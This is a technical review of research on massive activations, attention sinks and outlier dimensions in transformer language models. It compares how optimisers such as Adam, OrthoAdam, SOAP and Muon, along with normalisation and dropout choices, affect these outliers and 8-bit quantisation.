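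Almost any token can produce massive activations when it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in that position, and 31,887 of 32,000 produced them in Llama 2 7B, as did 127,956 of 128,256 in Llama 3 8B. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Full stops and newlines can also produce massive activations later in a text, because in some early attention heads they attend mainly to themselves, just as the first token can attend only to itself.

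Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single coordinate of the MLP's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether the spike occurs. The output becomes massive once the coordinate's value is high enough or, in some models, low enough. If they are right, the trigger is also tied to one axis. The formula alone doesn't imply this, since $s$ could point in any direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations first emerge at one layer in each model family, and attributes them jointly to the MLP's weights and the normalisation before it.

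Gated MLPs produce massive activations efficiently, but models can also develop them without gated MLPs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, following Llama's training recipe. The largest value in their standard model was 3,818. When they replaced each MLP with a single linear layer, it was still 688, and in an attention-only model it was 637. Extreme values in the residual stream therefore don't require the elementwise nonlinearity that privileges MLP neurons.

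### Why attention heads use the first token

Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token is the most common sink. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that it received more attention than any other token in up to 98% of cases in popular models such as Llama. A LessWrong post, *the curious case of the bos token*, found substantially more attention on the first token in Llama 3.2 than in Gemma 2.

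The outliers probably come from the softmax, the function that turns an attention head's scores into weights. These weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. It can limit the effect by attending to a token that contributes almost nothing, or the same thing every time. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, proposed that learning to do this produces the outliers. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, and it gets close to zero only when the scores differ greatly. Normalisation limits the size of the head's input, so an earlier MLP has to write a very large value for the scores to differ that much.

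"Quantizable Transformers" tested whether outliers arise because attention heads need a way to ignore tokens. It used BERT, an older model that usually has dropout, and found over 97% of the outliers at separators, full stops and commas. It then trained versions with a clipped softmax, which stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at zero and one, so that a head can ignore a token completely. With the best setting, the largest activation fell from 735 to 20 and the average kurtosis from 3,076 to 80, while the model predicted text slightly better. This supports the proposed cause but doesn't show how a model trained without dropout behaves.

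In Llama, normalisation also explains why tokens with massive activations work so well as attention sinks. For example, a token might have values of 2,622 and 1,547 in two of its 4,096 coordinates and about 0.2 in the rest. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which is about 48, so the two large values become 55 and 33 and the others shrink to about 0.004. Any two tokens with massive activations in the same proportions therefore look almost identical to the next attention layer, even if they began as different words. A head can learn to attend to this one vector by default. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that these tokens then add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position.

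Attention sinks and massive activations can exist separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed one part of their 7B model at a time and measured how common sinks were (the sink ratio) and the size of the largest activation.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and MLP layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
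| A bounded elementwise function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head, controlled by the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training on predictions early in the text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation removed most of the spike but left the sinks in place. Training only on later positions made the spike ten times larger and the sinks much rarer. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, and a model can predict text just as well without them. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* likewise disputes that they are the main cause of sinks, and argues that both massive activations and sinks limit how much attention mixes tokens. The elementwise function acts on each residual coordinate separately, so it gives the residual stream a privileged basis by design, yet the model that used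 it had one of the smallest spikes.

Giving attention heads another way to do nothing has had mixed results in removing large activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 whose heads each had an extra learned key and value, which let them attend to something outside the text. Massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same. But when they fixed the extra key and value at zero, massive activations remained. Kaul and colleagues tested the same idea by adding 1 to the softmax's denominator. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, but large values persisted in particular coordinates. They conclude that these values, which occur at all positions, need a separate explanation, and trace them to Adam, the usual optimiser.

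### Coordinates that are large at most tokens

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, came across these persistent outliers while trying to store models in less memory through quantisation, which rounds numbers to a small set of values. In a simple 8-bit version, the largest number in a group becomes 127 and the rest are scaled by the same factor. If the largest is 60, the rounded values are 0.47 apart and anything smaller than 0.24 becomes zero, so one large coordinate can erase the information in many ordinary ones.

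"LLM.int8(): 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for Transformers at Scale" classes a residual coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude is at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. These cut-offs were chosen partly for convenience, so that the smallest model in the study would have a single outlier. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates.

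The paper's best-known claim is that outliers spread suddenly at about 6.7 billion parameters, where the share of affected layers jumps from 65% to 100% and the share of affected token positions from 35% to 75%. The table below gives the paper's results for ten models, with dropout rates where known.

| Model | Parameters | Dropout rate | Outlier coordinates | Layers affected | Token positions affected |
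|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 0.1 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 0.1 | 2 | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 0.1 | 2 | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 0.1 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Meta, fairseq | 125M | Not listed | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| Meta, fairseq | 1.3B | Not listed | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Meta, fairseq | 2.7B | Not listed | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | Not listed | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Meta, fairseq | 6.7B | Not listed | 6 | 100% | 75% |
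| Meta, fairseq | 13B | Not listed | 7 | 100% | 73% |

The evidence that outliers increase suddenly comes from comparing GPT-J, from EleutherAI, with a slightly larger model from Meta. The two models had different developers and training software, so size may not explain the whole jump. Within Meta's series, the increase happens between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues also found that outliers increase smoothly as perplexity falls, which suggests that how well a model predicts text matters more than a particular size.

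The models depend heavily on the outliers. Setting at most seven outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while doing the same to seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%. But these results are weak evidence about training without dropout. Of these models, only the four versions of GPT-2 have a known dropout rate, and they were trained with dropout. GPT-J may have been trained without it, but this is a guess based on EleutherAI having trained GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia that way.

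Llama 2 provides better evidence that outlier dimensions and massive activations occur in different coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied almost the same criterion to it and found ten outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which had massive activations. This separation may not hold in every model, because Kaul and colleagues show a version of GPT-2 in which certain coordinates are large at every position and largest at the first.

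### A built-in preference for common words

Some outlier dimensions have a fairly simple function. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They ranked all the values in the layer by size and counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value was in the top 1%. By this definition, Llama 3 8B has 12 outlier dimensions out of 4,096, and Pythia-12B has 36 out of 5,120.

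Setting these coordinates to zero reduced Llama's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%, and Pythia's from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Pythia normally predicted 7,504 different tokens, compared with 11,116 without its outlier dimensions and 195 with only those dimensions. In the last case, it predicted "the" most often. Llama's most common predictions with only its outlier dimensions included "in", the comma and "and".

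Pythia's outlier dimensions favour common words almost equally in all contexts, including those that call for a different word. Macocco and colleagues looked at passages where the model predicted some other token, such as "States". The outlier dimensions still strongly favoured "the", about as much as in passages where the model predicted a common word. The model predicted "States" because the other dimensions together favoured it more.

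This pattern appeared in five of the eight models: Pythia, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen. OPT-13B has only four outlier dimensions, and removing them reduced its accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B behaved in much the same way. Unlike the other six models, OPT and Gemma use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, which may explain the difference at least as well as OPT's dropout does. The eighth model, Stable LM 2 12B, lost a lot of accuracy without its outlier dimensions but did not clearly favour particular tokens.

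The model could store a constant preference for common words in a vector spread over all 5,120 coordinates and make identical predictions, so the preference alone doesn't explain why training concentrated so much of it in 36. In Pythia, the final LayerNorm may partly explain this, because it has a separate learned scale and bias for each coordinate, and many of the largest scales and biases belong to outlier dimensions. In Llama 3, the last MLP's down-projection seems to be the only source among the weights examined.

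### Outliers during Pythia's training

Pythia is especially useful because EleutherAI also released checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues followed nine sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they divided the largest value in a layer by the median and averaged the result over ten texts.

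Massive activations were absent at the start of training. By the end, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B. The smallest model's ratio is well below the usual threshold for a massive activation, but the model has the same sharp spike in the middle of the network. In the middle layers of most models, the ratio was still rising when training ended at step 143,000. In the first and last few layers, it peaked early and then declined. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also reports that massive activations in Pythia-160M emerge in early layers and then persist. In related tests without residual connections, they still emerged but mostly did not reach later layers.

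The outlier dimensions in Pythia's last layer developed differently. Macocco and colleagues counted them at several checkpoints of Pythia-12B and measured accuracy with and without them.

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy with outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
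| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| End of training | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500, the model already predicted common words too often, even though it had almost no outlier dimensions. This preference moved into outlier dimensions later in training. By step 4,000 the model had 38 of them, but removing them made little difference, and 27 were no longer outliers by the end of training. This turnover suggests that which coordinates become outliers is somewhat arbitrary, as expected from the rotation symmetry of the residual stream.

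### What rotation removes

A random rotation would spread these outliers over all the coordinates, as in the earlier worked example. In Llama 2 7B, it would turn one value of 2,622 into 4,096 values with a typical size of about 41.

Llama's normalisation layers have a learned scale for each coordinate, so rotating the residual stream would ordinarily change the function the model computes. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that the next weight matrix can absorb this scale, which makes it possible to rotate without changing the function. The quantisation methods QuaRot and SpinQuant use this symmetry to rotate the residual stream before rounding, so that no single coordinate forces large rounding steps on the others. A random rotation would not help if the original axes were no different from random ones.

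Even after rotation, the first token's values would be about 200 times the typical value elsewhere in the text, because its whole vector is unusually long. The ratios for Pythia compare the largest value with the median over all tokens, so one long vector can make them high without any basis alignment. If Pythia-12B's ratio of 3,200 came from a single spike, a random rotation would reduce it only to about 170. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of basis alignment by itself. The stronger evidence is that the extreme values stay in the same few coordinates from one text to the next.

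Those few coordinates are enough to refute the claim that alignment in the residual stream requires dropout, but they are poor evidence that residual coordinates in general hold features. In Llama 2 7B, the two coordinates with massive activations and the ten outlier dimensions make up 0.3% of residual coordinates, and where researchers have identified their function, they mostly supply a constant. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser and represent nothing meaningful in the text.

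## Training runs that isolate the optimiser as a cause of outlier dimensions

Outliers stay in the same few residual coordinates. The main suspected cause is Adam, the optimiser used for most transformers, because it adjusts each parameter's step size separately. Researchers have tested this by rotating the residual stream during training, replacing Adam and changing its settings. In small models, an optimiser that doesn't favour the original coordinates can remove nearly all of the outliers, though in several experiments this worked only together with changes to the attention or normalisation layers.

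### How Adam treats each coordinate separately

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the parameters $\theta$ against the gradient $g$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, so the new parameters are $\theta - \eta g$. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

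$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Adam applies the squaring, the square root and the division to each entry separately. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Adam corrects both averages early in training, so its first step is almost exactly $\eta$ for every parameter, regardless of gradient size.

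If a researcher rotates the parameters $\theta$ with a matrix $Q$, the gradient $g$ becomes $Qg$, and the next SGD step gives $Q\theta - \eta Qg = Q(\theta - \eta g)$. This is the ordinary result rotated by $Q$, so SGD has no preferred axes. Adam has preferred axes because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries of $Qg$ gives a different result from squaring the entries of $g$ and then rotating.

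An example with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the first gradient is $(1, 0.1)$. Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it moves both parameters equally. After a 45-degree rotation, the gradient is $(0.64, 0.78)$. Adam again moves both coordinates equally, but rotating this step back gives $(1.41, 0)$, so the second parameter doesn't move. The table gives the steps as multiples of the learning rate.

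| Optimiser | Step in the original coordinates | Step in rotated coordinates, rotated back |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Dependence on the axes doesn't by itself explain why outliers form. Kaul and colleagues suggest that some parameters take disproportionately large steps because their average squared gradient is unusually small. For example, if a parameter's gradient stayed at 0.000001 and the learning rate were 0.001, SGD would move the parameter by only 0.00001 in 10,000 steps. Adam would move it by about 10, because dividing by the square root of the average squared gradient cancels the gradient's small size.

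In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues found that the residual coordinates with unusually large down-projection weights also had unusually small average squared gradients. This fits their explanation, but the outliers could also have caused the small gradients. Once one coordinate dominates a vector, the normalised vector barely depends on that coordinate's exact size, which would shrink its gradients.

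### Rotating the residual stream during training

Elhage and colleagues ruled out other causes of outlier dimensions to argue that Adam was responsible. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates were outlier dimensions. This count is generous, because a coordinate qualified if it had a single value above 6 anywhere in a batch of 131,072 tokens.

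They first removed LayerNorm's slight dependence on the axes, but the tails of the distribution were as heavy as before, or heavier.

They then considered rounding error. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might keep large and small features in separate coordinates because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. Rotating the trained model had ruled out rounding as a factor in its predictions, but rounding could still have affected the gradients during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in.

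In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the residual stream and the inverse rotation when writing back, so the layers all worked in one set of coordinates and the stream in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a set of coordinates.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Tails at the input to the MLP layers |
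|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | Heavy |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as heavy as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slight, mainly in early layers |

The outliers followed the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, and Adam works in those same coordinates. Results from the model with independent rotations indicate that a single layer can produce only slight alignment, and that strong outliers form only when many layers build on the same axes. After about a billion tokens, all three models predicted text equally well, so the alignment seems to be a side effect of training that isn't necessary for good prediction.

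Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the strongest remaining candidate cause, but they did not train a model with another optimiser, and they said some unidentified mechanism might contribute. They did not state whether they used dropout. If they applied it to the output of each layer before the rotation, it would have singled out the same coordinates as Adam, and these runs could not separate its effect from Adam's.

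### Replacing Adam with SGD

A LessWrong post describes training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which uses a running average of the gradient. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so 0 for a Gaussian) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD.

Both models in this experiment reached the same loss. This matters because SGD trains transformers poorly, and a model that has learned less might have fewer outliers for that reason alone. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, which was practical only because the model was so small. The post gives no dropout setting.

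Kaul and colleagues ran a broader comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. All runs in the table below used RMSNorm with a single learned scale and their modified softmax, which lets an attention head attend to nothing. RMSProp is an older optimiser that, like Adam, divides by the square root of an average squared gradient. OrthoAdam, which they designed, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back.

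| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |

SGD with momentum produced the best model in the table and still had a kurtosis of only 5, though SGD without momentum produced a worse model. Both SGD runs lasted eight times as long as the others. The extra training is unlikely to have removed outliers, because in most Pythia models massive activations in the middle layers were still growing when training ended.

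OrthoAdam is a more precise test than SGD because it keeps Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate and changes only which coordinates it scales. Models trained with OrthoAdam had almost the same perplexity as those trained with Adam, but no outliers. In this setting, therefore, the match between Adam's coordinates and the model's own caused the outliers.

### Separating OrthoAdam from the modified softmax

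In the best-known result from this work, using both OrthoAdam and the modified softmax in a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 reduced kurtosis at the first token from 1,657 to 3.1. At other tokens, kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0. Kaul and colleagues did not test the two changes separately at this size, but they did in smaller models.

| Model (130 million parameters) | Softmax | Optimiser | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
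|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | Modified | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | Modified | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 design | Ordinary | Adam | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 design | Modified | Adam | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 design | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2 design | Modified | OrthoAdam | 4.2 | 6.9 |

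In GPT-2, OrthoAdam removed most of the excess at ordinary tokens but had little effect at the first token, where the softmax mattered more. This fits the view of Kaul and colleagues that attention to the first token and outliers at all positions are unrelated problems. The Llama results don't fit that view, because OrthoAdam made no difference with the ordinary softmax but almost eliminated the outliers with the modified one. The optimiser and the softmax clearly interact as causes, at least in that architecture.

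Normalisation also affects outliers. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and the modified softmax but gave RMSNorm a separate learned scale for each coordinate, as in Llama, kurtosis was 381. With LayerNorm it was 188. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can arise without a normalisation layer that depends on the axes. These runs suggest that outliers can also arise without Adam's dependence on the original axes, if the normalisation layers depend on them instead.

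In the same set of runs, a model trained with OrthoAdam, the ordinary softmax and a single learned scale still had a kurtosis of 323. This result is harder to explain, because neither the optimiser nor the normalisation should have favoured the original axes. The comparison doesn't show what did, which is a good reason not to treat Adam as the only cause.

Kaul and colleagues do not state a dropout rate. They used Hugging Face's software, in which GPT-2's default rate is 0.1, so their GPT-2 models may well have been trained with dropout.

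### Learning rates, normalisation and a test without dropout

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, changed both the optimiser and the architecture. They define kurtosis differently from the other studies. They calculate the root mean square of each residual coordinate over many tokens, then measure how unequal these values are. The score is 1 if all coordinates are equally large, and equals the number of coordinates if only one is nonzero. A score of 1 here therefore corresponds roughly to a score of 3 in the other studies.

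Two of their experiments weakened Adam's scaling without replacing it. Reducing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 made outliers smaller without slowing training. Increasing $\epsilon$ also made them smaller. For the parameter with a steady gradient of 0.000001, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ would shrink each step by a factor of about 11, because $\epsilon$ would then be larger than the root of the average squared gradient. In models with 130 million parameters, outliers shrank steadily as He and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$. In a 7-billion-parameter model, setting $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed learning considerably.

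They also tested Shampoo and SOAP, two optimisers that adapt their steps without favouring the original axes. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, Shampoo keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$. One version of its update is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,L^{-1/4}\,M\,R^{-1/4}$$

where $M$ is the averaged gradient. If $G$ becomes $QG$, then $L$ becomes $QLQ^\top$, and the whole step simply rotates with $Q$. SOAP uses the axes of $L$ and $R$ that Shampoo finds, and runs Adam in those coordinates. He and colleagues compared Adam with SOAP, and the related optimiser AdaFactor with its own rotated version. In both pairs, rotation greatly reduced the outliers.

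In their experiment most relevant to dropout-free models, He and colleagues trained models with OPT's 125-million-parameter architecture from scratch on about 12 billion tokens. They turned dropout off before making the comparisons below. Gated attention, a design from Bondarenko and colleagues, lets each attention head ignore tokens. The "outlier protected" design replaces ordinary normalisation layers by scaling down what each layer adds to the residual stream and normalising the vectors inside the attention heads.

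| Design, without dropout | AdamW: kurtosis (perplexity) | AdamW with larger $\epsilon$ | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm | 61.4 (15.40) | 43.6 (15.19) | 5.1 (14.80) |
| Gated attention | 28.8 (14.99) | 16.0 (14.78) | 16.7 (14.65) |
| Outlier protected | 12.0 (14.96) | 6.0 (14.89) | 1.2 (14.71) |

AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, produced clear outliers in a standard transformer trained without dropout, and switching to SOAP removed most of them. SOAP also gave the lowest perplexity in every row, so poor training can't explain its smaller outliers.

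Kurtosis differs almost as much between the rows as between the columns. Even with AdamW, the outlier-protected design had a kurtosis of only 12, and a 7-billion-parameter version stayed under 10. Adam alone is therefore not enough to produce extreme outliers. He and colleagues attribute them to the combination of Adam's scaling and normalisation at the start of each layer, although changing the kind of normalisation made little difference. Every version they tried produced outliers, including one with no learned parameters.

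*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gives further evidence that architecture affects outliers. Its standard 160-million-parameter model developed an outlier in a fixed coordinate, with an excess kurtosis of 81. Normalising the attention queries and keys suppressed the outlier.

### Muon and larger models

Muon, a newer optimiser, is now a practical alternative to Adam for large models. It factors the averaged gradient of a weight matrix into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ their strengths, and takes the step $UV^\top$, which gives every direction equal strength. Rotating the residual stream by $Q$ changes the gradient to $QU\Sigma V^\top$ and the step to $QUV^\top$, so Muon also has no preferred axes.

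Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested Muon in a 1.4-billion-parameter model with the Llama architecture. Muon's usual recipe still trains the embeddings with Adam because this is faster. To keep any outliers in the embeddings from spreading, the researchers added a learned matrix between the embeddings and the residual stream. They also replaced Llama's normalisation with a version that has only one learned scale. Each model in the table was trained on 100 billion tokens.

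| Optimiser | Single-scale normalisation | Extra embedding matrix | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for all weight matrices | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

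Switching to Muon in the usual way reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using it for the embeddings as well had a much larger effect, which suggests that an axis preference in the embeddings alone can create outliers throughout the network. But the outliers disappeared only when Park and colleagues removed the other sources of axis preference too.

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimiser's effect on this result has to be separated from the architecture's. The table can't fully separate them because it has no run that combines Adam with both architectural changes. Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, since both groups found large outliers in models that combined Adam with single-scale normalisation.

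With all three changes, outliers also did not appear during a trillion-token training run. The finished model averaged 44.4 across ten benchmarks, slightly below the 45.9 of a comparable model trained with Adam. After both models were rounded to 4 bits, however, it scored 35.7 and the Adam model scored 26.5.

Several developers now use Muon for much larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and describes the usual recipe as keeping AdamW for the embeddings and output projections. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the model trained this way had nearly as many outliers as the one trained with Adam, so these large models may have outliers too. Measuring their residual streams would test this, ideally with the first token counted separately. In a smaller study of distillation, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activation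 kurtosis was slightly lower with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks.

Most of these studies do not say whether they used dropout.

| Study | Models | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 200M | Not stated |
| LessWrong comparison of Adam and SGD | 12M | Not stated |
| Kaul and colleagues | 60M to 1.4B, GPT-2 and Llama 2 designs | Not stated; software default of 0.1 for GPT-2 |
| He and colleagues, models of program code | 130M | Not stated |
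| He and colleagues, OPT architecture | 125M | None in the comparisons above |
| Park and colleagues | 1.4B, Llama design | Not stated |

Dropout can't explain a difference between two runs that share a dropout setting and differ only in their optimiser. If the runs that ended with a kurtosis near 3 did use dropout, they would also show that dropout at that rate doesn't create outlier dimensions by itself. Still, only the OPT-style runs directly show the optimiser's effect in models known to have been trained without dropout.

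### Why outliers exist and why they lie on axes

Attention sinks can lead a model to produce large values in any set of coordinates, so Adam might determine where outliers lie without causing them. Park and colleagues found that their outlier-free model still had attention sinks. In the model trained with Adam, the sinks relied on extreme values in a few coordinates of the attention heads' internal vectors, while in the outlier-free model the magnitude of these vectors was spread over many coordinates. Even so, the OrthoAdam results suggest that an ordinary softmax makes outliers more likely.

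He and colleagues derive an identity that helps to separate the two questions. Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row for each token and one column for each residual coordinate. Then

$$\sum_i (X^\top X)_{ii}^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 \;=\; \sum_{\alpha,\beta} (XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

For activations of a fixed overall size, the first sum is proportional to the paper's version of kurtosis. The second measures how strongly different coordinates vary together. The right-hand side depends only on the lengths of the tokens' vectors and how similar the vectors are to one another. Rotation changes neither, so a rotation that increases one sum on the left must decrease the other by the same amount.

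In the extreme case, every token has the same vector. If that vector lies on one axis of a 1,024-dimensional stream, the kurtosis is 1,024. If it is spread evenly over all the coordinates, the kurtosis is 1 and the second sum contains the rest. Anything that makes the tokens' vectors more alike therefore makes high kurtosis possible, but how high it is depends on the choice of axes.

He and colleagues found that, in models trained with Adam, the layers with the most similar token vectors also had the largest outliers. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the average correlation between tokens peaked above 0.8 and kurtosis peaked above 1,000. Pythia's token vectors are also very similar to one another. The link between similarity and outliers was no longer apparent with SOAP or the rotated version of AdaFactor, as expected if Adam's bias towards the original axes had produced it.

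Activation sizes in Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models suggest a similar division. In the 350-million-parameter model, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the largest value at ordinary tokens from 3,801 to 333, averaged over layers. Spreading a single value of 3,801 at random over the model's 1,024 coordinates would leave a largest value of about 410, so a change in the vector's direction could account for nearly all of the fall. At the first token, the largest value fell from 40,196 to 388, but spreading alone would have left about 4,300. The first token's vector must therefore also have become much shorter, probably because the modified softmax had removed the need for a sink.

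The effects of the two changes are harder to separate in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, because Kaul and colleagues made both at once. The largest value at ordinary tokens fell from 7,051 to 132. Spreading alone would have left about 570, so the vectors also became shorter, but it is unclear which change shortened them.

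## Training runs that vary the dropout rate

Most of the optimiser experiments kept dropout fixed, so they can't show how much dropout adds to basis alignment. Measuring this requires language models that differ only in dropout rate. A few researchers have trained such models, but they were studying accuracy, rounding to 8 bits or the editing of facts. Their results suggest that a dropout rate of 0.1 has little effect on outlier dimensions, but the evidence is limited and none of it concerns individual MLP neurons.

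### Four dropout rates at 6 billion parameters

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, investigated why some large models lose much of their accuracy when rounded to 8 bits while others lose almost none. Dettmers and colleagues had linked the problem to outlier dimensions that spread once models reach about 6.7 billion parameters, but Ahmadian and colleagues suspected the training settings. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model from scratch several times, varying a few settings between runs. Each run lasted up to 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens.

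The dropout rates were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. As in OPT, dropout acted on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers but not on the embeddings, so it could affect individual MLP neurons only indirectly.

After training, Ahmadian and colleagues rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits and tested the models on eight tasks. The change in the table is the relative change averaged over the tasks, so a fall from 50% to 49% on one task would count as −2%. The last column gives the number of outlier dimensions, using a relative threshold explained below.

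| Dropout rate | Accuracy before rounding | Accuracy after rounding | Average relative change | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.93% | 66.11% | +0.32% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 64.96% | 65.14% | +0.31% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 64.17% | 63.98% | −0.27% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 51.17% | 50.93% | −0.57% | 1 |

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that more dropout makes rounding more damaging. The order of the four results fits this, but the differences are small, and there is none between dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. Rounding also appeared to improve two of the models, but these gains are probably noise, since rounding discards information. Another model in the study appeared to improve by 0.77%, which is more than the difference between dropout rates of 0 and 0.4.

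Most of the loss at a rate of 0.4 comes from one task, Copa, which tests reasoning about causes and effects. Accuracy on Copa fell from 71.0% to 69.4%, or about eight questions in a test set of 500. Without this task, the average change at 0.4 is almost exactly zero. At 0.8, accuracy fell on six of the eight tasks, but this model was already poor. It scored 31% on HellaSwag, a test with four possible answers to each question, compared with 61% for the model trained without dropout.

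The other settings provide a comparison for the effect of changing the dropout rate. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and gradient clipping limits the size of unusually large gradients. Both bf16 and fp16 store numbers in 16 bits, but fp16 covers a narrower range, so very small numbers are more likely to become zero in fp16.

| Settings compared | Change with the first | Change with the second |
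|---|---|---|
| Dropout of 0 or 0.1 | +0.32% | +0.31% |
| Dropout of 0 or 0.8 | +0.32% | −0.57% |
| bf16 or fp16, weight decay 0.1 | +0.32% | −0.76% |
| bf16 or fp16, weight decay 0.01 | +0.77% | −1.73% |
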